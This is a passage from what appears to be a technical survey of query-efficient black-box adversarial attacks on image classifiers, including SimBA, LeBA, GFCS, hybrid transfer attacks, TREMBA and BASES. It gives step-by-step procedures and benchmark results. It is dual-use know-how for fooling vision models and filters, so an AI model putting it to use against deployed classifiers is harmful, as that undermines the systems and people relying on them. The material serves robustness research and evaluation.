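| ℓ∞, targeted | 2,971 (25.0%) | 2,123 (65.3%) | 985 (92.0%) |

ODS-RGF did best in every row. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) later traced most of its advantage over P-RGF to different default settings.

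With four surrogates, ODS-RGF also beat Square Attack under an ℓ2 bound of 5, averaging 144 queries against 647. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Square Attack was slightly ahead in untargeted attacks, with 60 queries against 78. In targeted attacks, ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries against Square Attack's 2,317, but it failed on 2.3% of images, while Square Attack failed on none. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ steps may lose some of the estimated gradient's accuracy because they use only the sign of each component.

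They also tested ODS with five small surrogates trained on 100 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared among the test images. They used the resulting directions in Boundary Attack, which uses only the victim's predicted labels. After 10,000 queries, the median adversarial perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 0.98, compared with 4.30 for ordinary Boundary Attack and 0.57 with surrogates trained on all the classes. Surrogates trained on other classes thus gave most of the benefit, although both sets of photographs came from ImageNet and probably had much in common.

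### SimBA: one direction at a time

An RGF step with 50 probes spends 51 queries before the image moves at all. SimBA, the attack that *Square Attack* used as a baseline under ℓ2 bounds, makes every query a possible step. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the procedure, which needs the victim's probability for the correct class and a set of directions that are all at right angles to each other:

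1. Pick a direction from the set at random, without putting it back.
2. Add a step of fixed length η along it and query the victim. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise subtract the same step from the image and query again. Keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither helps, leave the image as it was and go back to step 1.

Testing a direction therefore takes one or two queries. In the simplest set, each direction changes a single colour value. Another set uses cosine waves that run across the whole image, because low-frequency random noise is more likely to fool a network.

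Since the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation's ℓ2 length after T steps is at most η√T, a bound that *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) restates. With η = 0.2, the perturbation needs at least 625 accepted steps to reach a length of 5. The attack keeps its perturbations small without projection, but it moves slowly.

SimBA is easy to combine with a surrogate because it can use search directions from any source. When Tashiro and colleagues replaced SimBA's cosine waves with ODS directions from four surrogates, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 fell from 909 to 242, and the median perturbation length fell from 2.95 to 1.40. In targeted attacks, the average fell from 7,114 queries to 3,503.

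### LeBA: alternating transfer steps with queries

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), which adds three components to SimBA.

SimBA is equally likely to change any colour value, but a classifier is much more sensitive to some than to others. SimBA+ picks a value with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there, and blurs the change over the neighbouring pixels. The surrogate only guides where to make the change, and queries to the target model determine whether to add or subtract.

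SimBA++ adds a transfer step to SimBA+ every 20 iterations. The attacker runs a ten-step transfer attack on the surrogate, starting from the current image, and sends the result to the victim as one query. If the loss has improved, SimBA+ continues from the new image. Otherwise it continues from the old one. Transfer steps speed up the start of the search, and alternating them with SimBA+ makes the search less likely to get stuck, because a transfer step can change the whole image when no small local change helps.

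LeBA itself also tunes the surrogate on the victim's answers. Every query in the SimBA+ phase gives a pair of images that differ by a known change Δ, and two probabilities for the correct class, P before the change and P′ after it. For a small change, the victim's gradient along Δ is roughly log P′ − log P. Once the attack has stored 24 such pairs, it retrains the surrogate to reduce two errors:

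l_B = mean of [g_s · Δ − γ(log P′ − log P)]², and l_F = mean of [S − P]².

Here g_s is the gradient of the log of the surrogate's probability for the correct class, S is that probability, and γ corrects for the different scales of the two networks' gradients. If a change lowers the victim's probability from 0.80 to 0.76, its logarithm falls by 0.051. With γ at its initial value of 3, the surrogate's gradient should then predict a fall of 0.154. If it predicts 0.10, training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the difference. In the terms used for QueryNet, l_B improves gradient similarity and l_F improves prediction similarity.

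Yang and colleagues used the same 1,000 images, ℓ2 bound, surrogate and budget as Cheng and colleagues. These are the average queries for successful attacks:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, coarse grid | 637.4 | 270.5 | 393.1 |
| Square Attack | 351.9 | 401.4 | 142.3 |
| SimBA, with blurred changes | 874.5 | 873.9 | 423.3 |
| SimBA+ | 725.2 | 717.0 | 365.9 |
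| SimBA++ | 295.7 | 187.3 | 166.0 |
| LeBA | 243.8 | 178.7 | 145.5 |

LeBA succeeded on 99.4%, 99.9% and 99.9% of the images, while its transfer attack without queries succeeded on only 49.0%, 68.6% and 51.3%. The transfer steps save far more queries than any other component, cutting the average on ResNet-50 by about three quarters. Tuning the surrogate saves another 18% on Inception v3 but only 5% on ResNet-50. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, still did slightly better than LeBA on VGG-16.

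If each failed attack on Inception v3 counted as 10,000 queries, LeBA's average would rise from 243.8 to about 302 and Square Attack's from 351.9 to about 410. Yang and colleagues report such averages in their supplement.

The benefit of tuning the surrogate carries over to new images. After tuning on the first 1,000 images, the attack with the frozen surrogate needed 151.3 queries on average for a fresh set of 1,000 on Inception v3, against 183.0 with the untuned surrogate. On VGG-16 the averages were much closer, at 96.2 and 98.6. Tuning therefore helps mainly when an attacker has many images to change, and it helps more when the surrogate is initially less similar to the victim.

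Most of the benefit of learning comes from matching gradients. With the gradient-matching loss l_B alone, the average on Inception v3 was 257.8 queries, compared with 276.8 with l_F alone. When Yang and colleagues left the surrogate fixed and trained a second network to correct its gradients, the average was 286.5, hardly better than with no learning. The benefit also depends on the surrogate. Tuning helped with three ResNets, but with VGG-16 the average stayed at about 337 queries, although the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

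### GFCS: surrogate gradients first

Lord and colleagues thought that all these attacks trusted the surrogate too little. Their own attack, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), needs no gradient estimate, mixing coefficient or training. At each step it does the following:

1. Pick one of the surrogates at random and compute the gradient of its margin loss at the current image, scaled to length 1.
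2. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient, project the result back inside the bound, and query the victim. If the victim's loss hasn't improved, try the opposite step.
3. If neither helps, go on to the next surrogate.
4. If every surrogate's gradient has failed at this image, try ODS directions from randomly chosen surrogates until one of them helps.
5. After any success, go back to step 1 from the new image.

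The margin loss compares the two classes that the victim currently ranks highest, even when the surrogate ranks others higher. ODS samples from the "coimage", the space of directions to which the surrogate responds, at least for small changes.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 correctly classified images per victim, with the ℓ2 bound from Cheng and colleagues. The table gives the median number of queries with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. LeBA has no figure for ResNet-50 because its code crashed.

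| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA with ODS directions, step 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA with ODS directions, step 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| LeBA | 8 | – | 27 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

GFCS succeeded on 99.90%, 99.85% and 98.60% of the images. With four surrogates, its median query count on Inception v3 fell to 9 and its success rate rose to 99.40%. In targeted attacks with four surrogates, it again needed fewer queries than SimBA with ODS directions. Making SimBA's step ten times as long cut its queries by a factor of about eight, which supports the criticism that the shorter step was too cautious.

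Lord and colleagues report only median query counts, which don't show how long the longest searches take. Their plots show a dense group of images on which the attack succeeds within about ten queries, nearly always using surrogate gradients alone. A more scattered group also needs the ODS fallback, which typically uses about ten times as many queries on those images as the gradients do.

The fallback is still necessary. With one surrogate, the gradients alone succeeded on only 58.55% of images against VGG-16, 75.90% against ResNet-50 and 38.25% against Inception v3. With four surrogates, they succeeded on 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%. On Inception v3, even the complete attack with one surrogate failed on 1.4% of images, compared with 0.05% for ODS-RGF, so an attacker who must succeed on every image might prefer ODS-RGF even though it is slower.

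To test whether a surrogate is needed, Lord and colleagues collected adversarial directions from many images, computed the set of orthogonal directions that best summarized them, and ran SimBA with that set. These directions worked better than single pixels but no better than cosine waves, and GFCS far outperformed SimBA with either set. Unlike a fixed set, a surrogate supplies a new direction for the image the attack has reached.

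Lord and colleagues conclude that all the networks they examined are similar to one another, because GFCS relies entirely on that similarity and succeeds. The conclusion holds for networks like these, but all of them were convolutional and trained on ImageNet. The tests included no vision transformers, on which transfer attacks from convolutional surrogates do much worse. GFCS also needs only fairly weak similarity, because a step has to improve the victim's loss in just one of two opposite directions, within a generous bound. Since the search checks every step, even the very slight agreement between the gradients of different networks can be enough. Lord and colleagues leave open whether some classes of network respond to different features, which would defeat the attack.

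### What happens with 8-bit images

An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels. Laboratory attacks usually send 32-bit numbers, which can express far smaller changes. In *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates*, which introduced QueryNet, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) reran SimBA and the three attacks that Yang and colleagues built on it, with every query reduced to 8 bits. The victim was a ResNet-50 that classified 87.91% of the ImageNet test images correctly, and the ℓ∞ bound was 16/255.

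| Attack | Accuracy left, 32-bit | Average queries, 32-bit | Accuracy left, 8-bit | Average queries, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 10.2% | 179.3 | 29.0% | 486.7 |
| SimBA+ | 10.1% | 178.4 | 26.7% | 382.5 |
| SimBA++ | 4.0% | 140.6 | 29.0% | 405.3 |
| LeBA | 1.1% | 120.6 | 11.9% | 538.8 |

With 8-bit instead of 32-bit queries, LeBA's average rose from 120.6 to 538.8 queries, its median from 27 to 45, and the victim's remaining accuracy from 1.1% to 11.9%. LeBA's 8-bit average is the highest in the table partly because it broke many images on which the other attacks failed. At twice the bound, its average rose from 33.2 to 84.2 queries, and it still broke nearly every image. Yang and colleagues designed LeBA for ℓ2 bounds, so even its 32-bit figures here may understate its performance.

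These attacks rely on small changes to the image, and rounding can erase a change of less than half a level before the image reaches the victim model. Gradient estimation should be affected most. With Cheng and colleagues' settings, a P-RGF probe typically changes each colour value by about 0.0001, while neighbouring levels are 0.0039 apart. If the probes were sent as 8-bit files, nearly every probe of an 8-bit image would round back to the image itself, and the measured slope would be zero. Longer probes would still differ from the image after rounding but would measure the slope less accurately. Rounding should affect Square Attack much less, because at a bound of 16/255 it changes a colour value by up to 32 levels at a time.

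## Transfer first, then Square Attack: hybrid attacks

P-RGF, LeBA and GFCS use the surrogate throughout the search. An attacker can also use surrogates only at the start, by running a complete transfer attack and querying further only if it fails. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea along with retraining the surrogates on the victim model's outputs and attacking the easiest images first.

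They also considered using the surrogates' gradients to guide the search, but dropped the idea because, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, those gradients were almost orthogonal to the victim's. They concluded that simply adding the two together wouldn't work, but left open whether a subtler method might. P-RGF and GFCS both use surrogate gradients successfully.

Their attack handles each image as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent on several surrogates at once, using the sum of their losses.
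2. Send the result to the victim. If it fools the victim, the image has cost one query.
3. If not, start a query attack from the failed candidate instead of the original photograph. The bound ε still applies to the distance from the photograph, so the final image is no more distorted than usual.
4. Store the images and answers from the search, and retrain the surrogates on them from time to time.

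### Starting from a failed candidate

Suya and colleagues used two query attacks that estimate gradients, NES and AutoZOOM. AutoZOOM is a descendant of ZOO that searches in a compressed version of the image. Each attack tried to make the victim predict the class to which it gave the lowest probability, which makes the test hard. The victims in the table below had no defences. The test used 1,000 images each from MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.05), and 100 from ImageNet (ε = 0.05).

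To get the average cost, they divided all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of adversarial examples found.

| Victim | Query attack | Success alone | Success with surrogates | Queries alone | Queries with surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | NES | 77.5% | 89.2% | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
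| CIFAR-10 | NES | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | NES | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

(The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, but these averages show that the real limit was higher.)

Surrogates save queries because some candidates fool the victim at once and the failed ones give the search a better start. The CIFAR-10 test with NES shows how much each contributes, because the attack succeeded on almost every image with or without surrogates. The candidates fooled the victim on 63.6% of the images. On the rest, NES needed an average of 1,632 queries when it started from the photograph and 934 when it started from the failed candidate. If the attacker had sent the candidates but started every search from the photograph, the average over all images would have been about 0.364 × 1,632 + 1, or 595.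 The candidates that worked at once therefore saved about 500 queries per image, and the better starting points saved about 250 more.

On ImageNet only 3.4% of the candidates worked, so nearly all the savings came from better starting points. For images where the candidates failed, the average fell from 19,030 to 14,939 queries for NES and from 45,166 to 31,174 for AutoZOOM. The transfer step was fairly weak because it used plain projected gradient descent, without momentum or input variation. Suya and colleagues expected stronger transfer attacks to fit into the same scheme.

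Transfer candidates that failed to fool the victim were rarely worse starting points than the original images. On the undefended MNIST victim, they were worse for at most 28 of the 1,000 images. Against adversarially trained victims, however, candidates from normally trained surrogates saved few queries.

### Retraining the surrogates

A query attack produces hundreds of labelled images near the victim's decision boundary, which the attacker can reuse without making more queries. Suya and colleagues added the images that the attack had moved along its estimated gradient to the surrogates' training data, but left out the random probes. They retrained the surrogates after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10.

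On MNIST, this cut the average number of queries from 282 to 194 with AutoZOOM and from 1,000 to 671 with NES. It also raised the share of new images on which candidates fooled the victim from 60.6% to about 75%.

Retraining made the attacks worse on CIFAR-10. The share of successful candidates fell from 65.6% to 19.7% with AutoZOOM and to 40.7% with NES. The average number of queries rose from 276 to 459 with AutoZOOM and from 340 to 427 with NES. Suya and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that the images from one search are too similar to each other to be good training data. They did not try retraining on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

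LeBA gains modestly from retraining on ImageNet, possibly because it focuses on matching gradients and near-identical images are useful for that. However, the two attacks also differ in many other ways.

### Easy images first

An attacker who needs a certain number of adversarial examples, and doesn't care which images they come from, can save many queries by choosing images that are easy to attack. Among the ImageNet images that resisted the transfer step, NES needed an average of 1,522 queries for the easiest tenth, compared with 14,828 across all of them.

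The attacker has to recognize the easy images before attacking them. Suya and colleagues do this in two phases. In the first, the attacker sends each candidate to the target once, starting with those that fool the most surrogates and breaking ties by the fewest steps taken to build them. The attacker can get both counts without querying the target.

In the second phase, the attacker runs the query attack on the remaining images, starting with those whose candidates have the lowest loss on the victim. The attacker already knows these losses from the first phase, and a low loss suggests that the candidate is close to succeeding.

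On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the attacker needed about 20 queries for the first ten successes in the first phase, compared with 101 when it tried the images in random order. In the second phase, ten more successes took 1,248 queries with the images ordered by the victim's loss, 3,465 with them ordered by the number of surrogate steps, and 26,336 in random order.

The next table shows the whole procedure on ImageNet, with AutoZOOM as the query attack and 100 images to choose from. The last column is a lower limit that assumes the attacker knows in advance how many queries each image needs.

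| Adversarial examples wanted | Easy images first | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 15,046 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 45,136 | 2 |
| 5 | 18,351 | 135,406 | 3,992 |
| 10 | 78,844 | 285,855 | 34,949 |

The number of queries jumps between two and five successful attacks because only about three of the 100 candidates transfer, and after that the attacker has to run full searches.

Ordering works less well without surrogates. When Suya and colleagues ranked the original ImageNet photographs by the victim's loss, the first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. Ordering helps an attacker who needs, say, ten pictures out of 100 to get past a filter, but it saves no queries for one who wants to change a particular picture or all of them.

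### Hybrid-Square

NES and AutoZOOM need far more queries than Square Attack, so a hybrid built on Square Attack should do better. Suya and colleagues built one in their later survey and called it Hybrid-Square. The attacker uses surrogate models to create a candidate adversarial example for each image, sends it to the target model, and runs Square Attack on the images whose candidates fail.

They compared it with ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose its probes, in a setting taken from Tashiro and colleagues.

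| Attack | Surrogates used | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | four | 100% | 117 |

The figures for the first two attacks, and so the saving of 2,200 queries, come from Tashiro and colleagues' targeted ℓ∞ test on ResNet-50, which used ε = 0.05, 300 images, a random target class for each image and up to 60,000 queries per image. In their easier, untargeted test, Square Attack needed only 60 queries, so a transfer step could have saved at most 59.

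It isn't clear which surrogates Hybrid-Square used. The survey follows the setup of Tashiro and colleagues, who used VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2, but for the details of the transfer step it refers to an appendix that lists DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This matters because the victim in this test is a ResNet-50. If the appendix's list applied here, the attacker would have had a network of the same design, perhaps even an exact copy. The appendix also gives a slightly larger default bound, 16/255, or about 0.063.

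### What an average of 117 queries implies

Every image costs one query for its candidate, and an image that resists also costs a search. If a share t of the candidates succeed and a search on a resisting image takes c queries on average, then

average queries = 1 + (1 − t) · c.

If the resisting images take as many queries as images in general, c is 2,317. An average of 117 queries then gives 1 − t = 116/2,317, or 5%, so about 95% of the candidates succeeded.

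This is only a rough estimate, because images that resist transfer are usually harder for query attacks too. In the CIFAR-10 test, NES without surrogates needed 1,632 queries on these images, compared with 1,091 on all images. On MNIST, AutoZOOM needed 3,248 compared with 1,610. Transfer success also varies widely between images. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), examples built on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 29.4% of all images, 69.2% of a group classed as easy and 7.4% of a group classed as hard.

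If the images that resisted transfer in the Hybrid-Square test took twice Square Attack's average number of queries, 97.5% of the transferred candidates would have had to succeed. That is high for targeted attacks. In the survey's own transfer tests, the better attacks reached only 70% to 85%, even with long runs and a slightly larger perturbation bound. If 85% had succeeded, Square Attack could have averaged only about 770 queries on the remaining images, a third of its normal number, although those images should have been harder than normal.

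One possible explanation is that the search started from the failed candidate. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, starting this way reduced the queries AutoZOOM needed from 3,248 to 770 on MNIST images that resisted the transfer attack. Square Attack would have to skip its usual initial stripes, because they reset every colour value and would erase the candidate. The survey does not mention skipping the stripes or give the share of candidates that succeeded.

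A few images can also change the average a lot. With 300 images, one search of 30,000 queries would add 100 to it, which is why Lord and colleagues report only medians. But the median would be a single query for any attack whose candidates succeed more than half the time, so it would give little information about the hard images. The most useful report would give both the share of candidates that succeeded and the number of queries the remaining searches used.

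### Comparing attacks with equal knowledge

Suya and colleagues deliberately kept Hybrid-Square simple to show that ODS-RGF had been compared with too weak a baseline. Tashiro and colleagues gave ODS-RGF four surrogates and compared it with a Square Attack that had none, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the method from that of the surrogates. The survey recommends comparing attacks that assume the same knowledge, and adapting an older attack when the new one assumes more.

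Giving Square Attack the surrogates is an easy way to do this with almost no risk. If a candidate fails and the search then starts afresh from the stripes, the attacker has wasted one query, so on average the combination needs at most one more query per image than Square Attack alone, however bad the surrogates are.

The LeBA results from Yang and colleagues show why this baseline matters. On Inception v3, LeBA averaged 243.8 queries against Square Attack's 351.9, and its transfer attack alone fooled the victim on 49.0% of the images. If Square Attack had needed its usual average on the other 51%, the combination would have averaged about 180 queries, fewer than LeBA. If Square Attack would have needed almost no queries on the images that transferred, the average would have stayed near 352. We can't tell from the published figures which estimate is closer, or whether LeBA's further queries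 to the surrogate and its retraining are worthwhile. Lord and colleagues also included Square Attack in their GFCS comparison only in its surrogate-free form.

ODS-RGF could also start from a transfer candidate. Tashiro and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment, and it did about as well as one of the strongest surrogate-based attacks of the time. The survey compares Hybrid-Square only with ordinary ODS-RGF, so its result shows that a transfer step helps a great deal in this setting, but not that Square Attack is a better second step than ODS-RGF.

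Attackers also differ in what they can learn about the victim. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that transfer attacks often rely, without acknowledging it, on the victim's training data and number of classes. *TransferBench* argues that earlier tests of attacks that refine an ensemble of surrogates with a few queries were too optimistic, because they ignored the choice of surrogates and robust victims and never checked whether the queries were needed. A hybrid attack should beat its query step alone, which is the check in the survey, and also its transfer step alone.

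### What the surrogates cost

Andriushchenko and colleagues, and later Oe and colleagues (2025), object that query counts leave out the work of training surrogates, which is especially large for ImageNet. By this argument, Hybrid-Square's 117 queries understate the total work it requires, while Square Attack's 2,317 do not, because Square Attack needs no surrogates.

The objection is much weaker for ordinary photographs, because all the ImageNet surrogates in these tests were networks that anyone can download. The attacker only has to run the computation for each image, which took up to six minutes in the survey's transfer tests, whereas Square Attack needs almost no local computation.

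Whether saving queries matters more than saving time on surrogates depends on the situation. Some companies ship a model to the customer's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters. The customer can then query the model without limit, so an attacker would have little reason to spend time on surrogates just to save queries.

If no suitable model is available to download, the attacker needs data like the victim's to train surrogates, and Tashiro and colleagues note that the actual training data are usually out of reach. Their surrogates trained on 100 other ImageNet classes gave Boundary Attack most of the benefit of surrogates trained on all the classes, but they helped SimBA less. In untargeted attacks they cut SimBA's average from 909 queries to 491, compared with 242 for surrogates trained on all the classes. In targeted attacks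 they cut it only from 7,114 to 6,925.

An attacker without data can try to copy the victim model by querying it, but this can take more queries than it saves. Suya and colleagues mention one such method that needs at least 4 million queries for a model trained on CIFAR-10's small images. Even if the copy then saved 2,200 queries per image, as the surrogates did in the Hybrid-Square test, it would take about 1,800 attacked images to make up for the queries used to build it.

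## Searching a small space built from surrogates: TREMBA and BASES

An attacker with suitable surrogates can also use them to shrink the space that the queries have to search. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and each query measures the effect of only one change to them. By the formula for random gradient estimation, 50 probes in that space give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.018. The same number of probes gives about 0.18 in 1,568 dimensions, the size of TREMBA's search space, and about 0.85 in 20 dimensions, the size of BASES's.

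A small search space helps only if it contains perturbations that fool the victim. AutoZOOM searches a compressed version of the image, but its autoencoder learns only to reproduce pictures. In the targeted ImageNet tests in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019), AutoZOOM succeeded on 26% to 32% of images, while NES, which searches all the pixels, succeeded on 94% to 98%. The paper introduces TREMBA, which learns its search space from surrogates.

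### TREMBA: a code that becomes a perturbation

TREMBA's generator has two parts. An encoder E turns the image x into a short code z, and a decoder D turns the code into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh(D(z)), with z = E(x).

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation never exceeds ε and needs no clipping to the bound. The attacker trains the generator to fool a surrogate f by minimizing

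max( f_y(x + δ) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x + δ), −κ ).

This is the margin loss with a floor at −κ. An ordinary attack can stop when the margin falls below zero, but Huang and Zhang set κ to 200, so the generator keeps learning to widen the wrong class's lead after the surrogate misclassifies the image. A wider lead on the surrogate makes the perturbation more likely to transfer. For a targeted attack, the targeted margin loss replaces the first term.

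Training needs no queries. With a new image, the attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the code z = E(x), decode it and send the resulting image to the victim. If this fools the victim, the image has cost one query.
2. Otherwise draw b = 20 nearby codes, z + σu_k, where each u_k is Gaussian noise. Decode each one, send the image and record the victim's margin loss L_k.
3. Update the code by z ← z − (η / bσ) · Σ L_k u_k, where η is the step size, and go back to step 2.

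The last two steps apply NES to the code instead of the pixels. A small change in the code changes the whole perturbation, but only in ways the decoder has learned. When Huang and Zhang trained a generator for the target class "tench", a kind of fish, its perturbations contained patterns like fish scales. They argue that different networks rely on such patterns, whereas the noise from projected gradient descent is more specific to one network.

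They used VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together as the surrogate, trained the generator on 49,000 ImageNet validation images and attacked 1,000 others. The table gives the average number of queries for the target class "tench", with ε = 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries. If an attack succeeded on fewer images than the most successful attack, its average includes 50,000 queries for each image of the difference, so that the attacks can be compared fairly.

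| Victim | NES | NES from a transfer candidate | P-RGF from a transfer candidate | TREMBA | TREMBA's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 12,283 | 6,854 | 2,262 | 853 | 98.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 14,418 | 8,737 | 6,309 | 1,206 | 96.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 12,538 | 8,627 | 7,263 | 1,124 | 98.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 10,276 | 9,375 | 10,048 | 1,210 | 99.2% |

All the attacks except plain NES and Parsimonious, which use no surrogate, had the same surrogates, so comparing them isolates how each one uses them. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA averaged 61 to 183 queries, compared with 499 to 569 for Parsimonious. At ε = 0.05, TREMBA's averages fell to between 8 and 27. Since every search step takes 20 queries, an average of 8 means the first code must have fooled the victim on more than 60% of the images.

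TREMBA also did best in Huang and Zhang's tests on adversarially trained networks, where the surrogate was another adversarially trained network. It succeeded on 49.6% of ImageNet images with an average of 5,985 queries, while AutoZOOM, the next best, succeeded on 38.8% with 14,605. On CIFAR-10, TREMBA succeeded on 42.7% with 2,528 queries and AutoZOOM on 33.7% with 14,870.

These tests left out SignHunter, which uses no surrogate. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared it with TREMBA on defended networks in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, with a budget of 10,000 queries. SignHunter succeeded on 60.1% of ImageNet images with an average of 1,585 queries, while TREMBA succeeded on 51.3% with an average of 3,952.

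For targeted attacks, TREMBA needs a separate generator for each target class, and Huang and Zhang trained each one for 500 passes through the data. To be able to target any ImageNet class, an attacker would need 1,000 generators.

### BASES: searching over the weights of an ensemble

In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) reduced the search to one weight per surrogate. An ordinary ensemble attack fixes these weights and produces one image, so the attacker has nothing else to send if that image fails. Their method, BASES, changes the weights and builds a new image for each set.

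With N surrogates f_1 to f_N, weights w_1 to w_N that add up to 1, and a target class t, the candidate image is

x*(w) = the image within the bound that minimizes Σ w_i · L(f_i(x̂), t),

where L is the targeted margin loss. The attacker looks for the weights w that minimize the victim's loss on x*(w). This gives two nested loops.

The inner loop runs on the attacker's own machine, where it takes ten steps of projected gradient descent on the weighted loss and returns one image. The outer loop queries the victim, starting with the image built from equal weights. If this fails, it picks one surrogate and makes two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by a small step η and one with it lowered by η. It rescales each set to add up to 1, and the inner loop builds an image from each. The outer loop sends both images and keeps the weights that gave the lower victim loss, even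 if both losses are higher than the previous image's. It then moves on to the next surrogate.

Suppose there are three surrogates, A, B and C, and the victim happens to resemble C. With η = 0.1, a run might go like this, with invented values for the victim's loss:

| Query | Change | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.8 |
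| 2 | A up | 0.394 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 1.0 |
| 3 | A down | 0.259 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.5 |
| 4 | B up | 0.236 | 0.428 | 0.337 | 0.6 |
| 5 | B down | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.412 | 0.2 |
| 6 | C up | 0.262 | 0.273 | 0.465 | −0.1 |

Query 3 gives a lower loss than query 2, so the attack keeps the weights from query 3 and changes B's weight next. It succeeds at query 6, when the victim's loss falls below zero.

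Three weights can steer 150,528 colour values because the inner loop follows the sign of the weighted gradient. At a colour value where the slopes of the three surrogates' losses are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.6, equal weights give a combined slope of 0.033, so the inner loop lowers the value. The weights from query 6 give −0.090, so the inner loop raises it by the same amount. Wherever the surrogates' slopes have opposite signs, changing the weights can reverse the perturbation.

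### About three queries per image

Cai and colleagues tested BASES with 20 surrogates from Torchvision, a public collection of pretrained networks. They attacked 1,000 images with ε = 16/255, using the target class the dataset supplied for each image. They limited BASES to 50 queries per image and the other attacks to 500. The table gives success rates and average queries.

| Victim | BASES, untargeted | BASES, targeted | GFCS, targeted | TREMBA, targeted | Transfer, then Square Attack, targeted |
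|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.8%, 1.2 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 89.1%, 101 | 89.2%, 92 | 64.7%, 34 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9%, 1.2 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 95.2%, 76 | 90.5%, 70 | 83.8%, 25 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 100%, 1.2 | 99.7%, 1.8 | 92.9%, 86 | 85.1%, 100 | 84.3%, 25 |

GFCS had the same 20 surrogates, but TREMBA had only four and attacked six fixed classes, because Cai and colleagues used Huang and Zhang's trained generators. The last column shows that Square Attack is weak at small budgets. On DenseNet-121, 75.5% of the images built with equal weights reached the target class. Square Attack then succeeded on only a third of the remaining images within 500 queries, a much smaller budget than Hybrid-Square had.

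Most of BASES's success thus comes from the first query, which is a plain transfer attack with 20 surrogates. The search helps most on VGG-19, where the success rate rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50 queries.

The weights can't have moved far in those 50 queries. Each of the 20 weights starts at 0.05, and Cai and colleagues set the step size η to 0.005. Fifty queries allow 24 updates, so most weights change once, by a tenth of their value. Step sizes from 0.001 to 0.02 worked about equally well, as did following the exact gradient of the victim's loss.

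Part of the gain may therefore come simply from sending more candidates, each better optimized than the last. The attack keeps the best perturbation from each round, and the inner loop can start from it, so later candidates have had many more than ten gradient steps. In tests by Suya and colleagues, longer runs alone also helped targeted transfer attacks.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran BASES against VGG-19, saved every candidate, and sent the candidates in the same order to six other networks that returned only labels. Although the candidates had been tuned to VGG-19, almost every targeted attack succeeded on five of the networks. On the sixth, the vision transformer ViT-L/16, success rose from 18% to 63%. Continuing the inner loop with the weights held equal would show how much the victim's scores contribute.

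BASES saves queries by doing more computation. With 20 surrogates, one candidate took about 18 seconds on a 2018-era graphics card, so an image that used all 50 queries took about 15 minutes. BASES never changes its surrogates, whereas LeBA and QueryNet train theirs on the victim's outputs.

### Learning the distribution of perturbations

TREMBA's generator gives each image one starting code. CG-Attack, by Feng and colleagues, learns a whole probability distribution of promising perturbations for each image. Its core is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple Gaussian noise into samples from a complicated distribution:

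η = g_{x,φ}(μ + σ · z₀).

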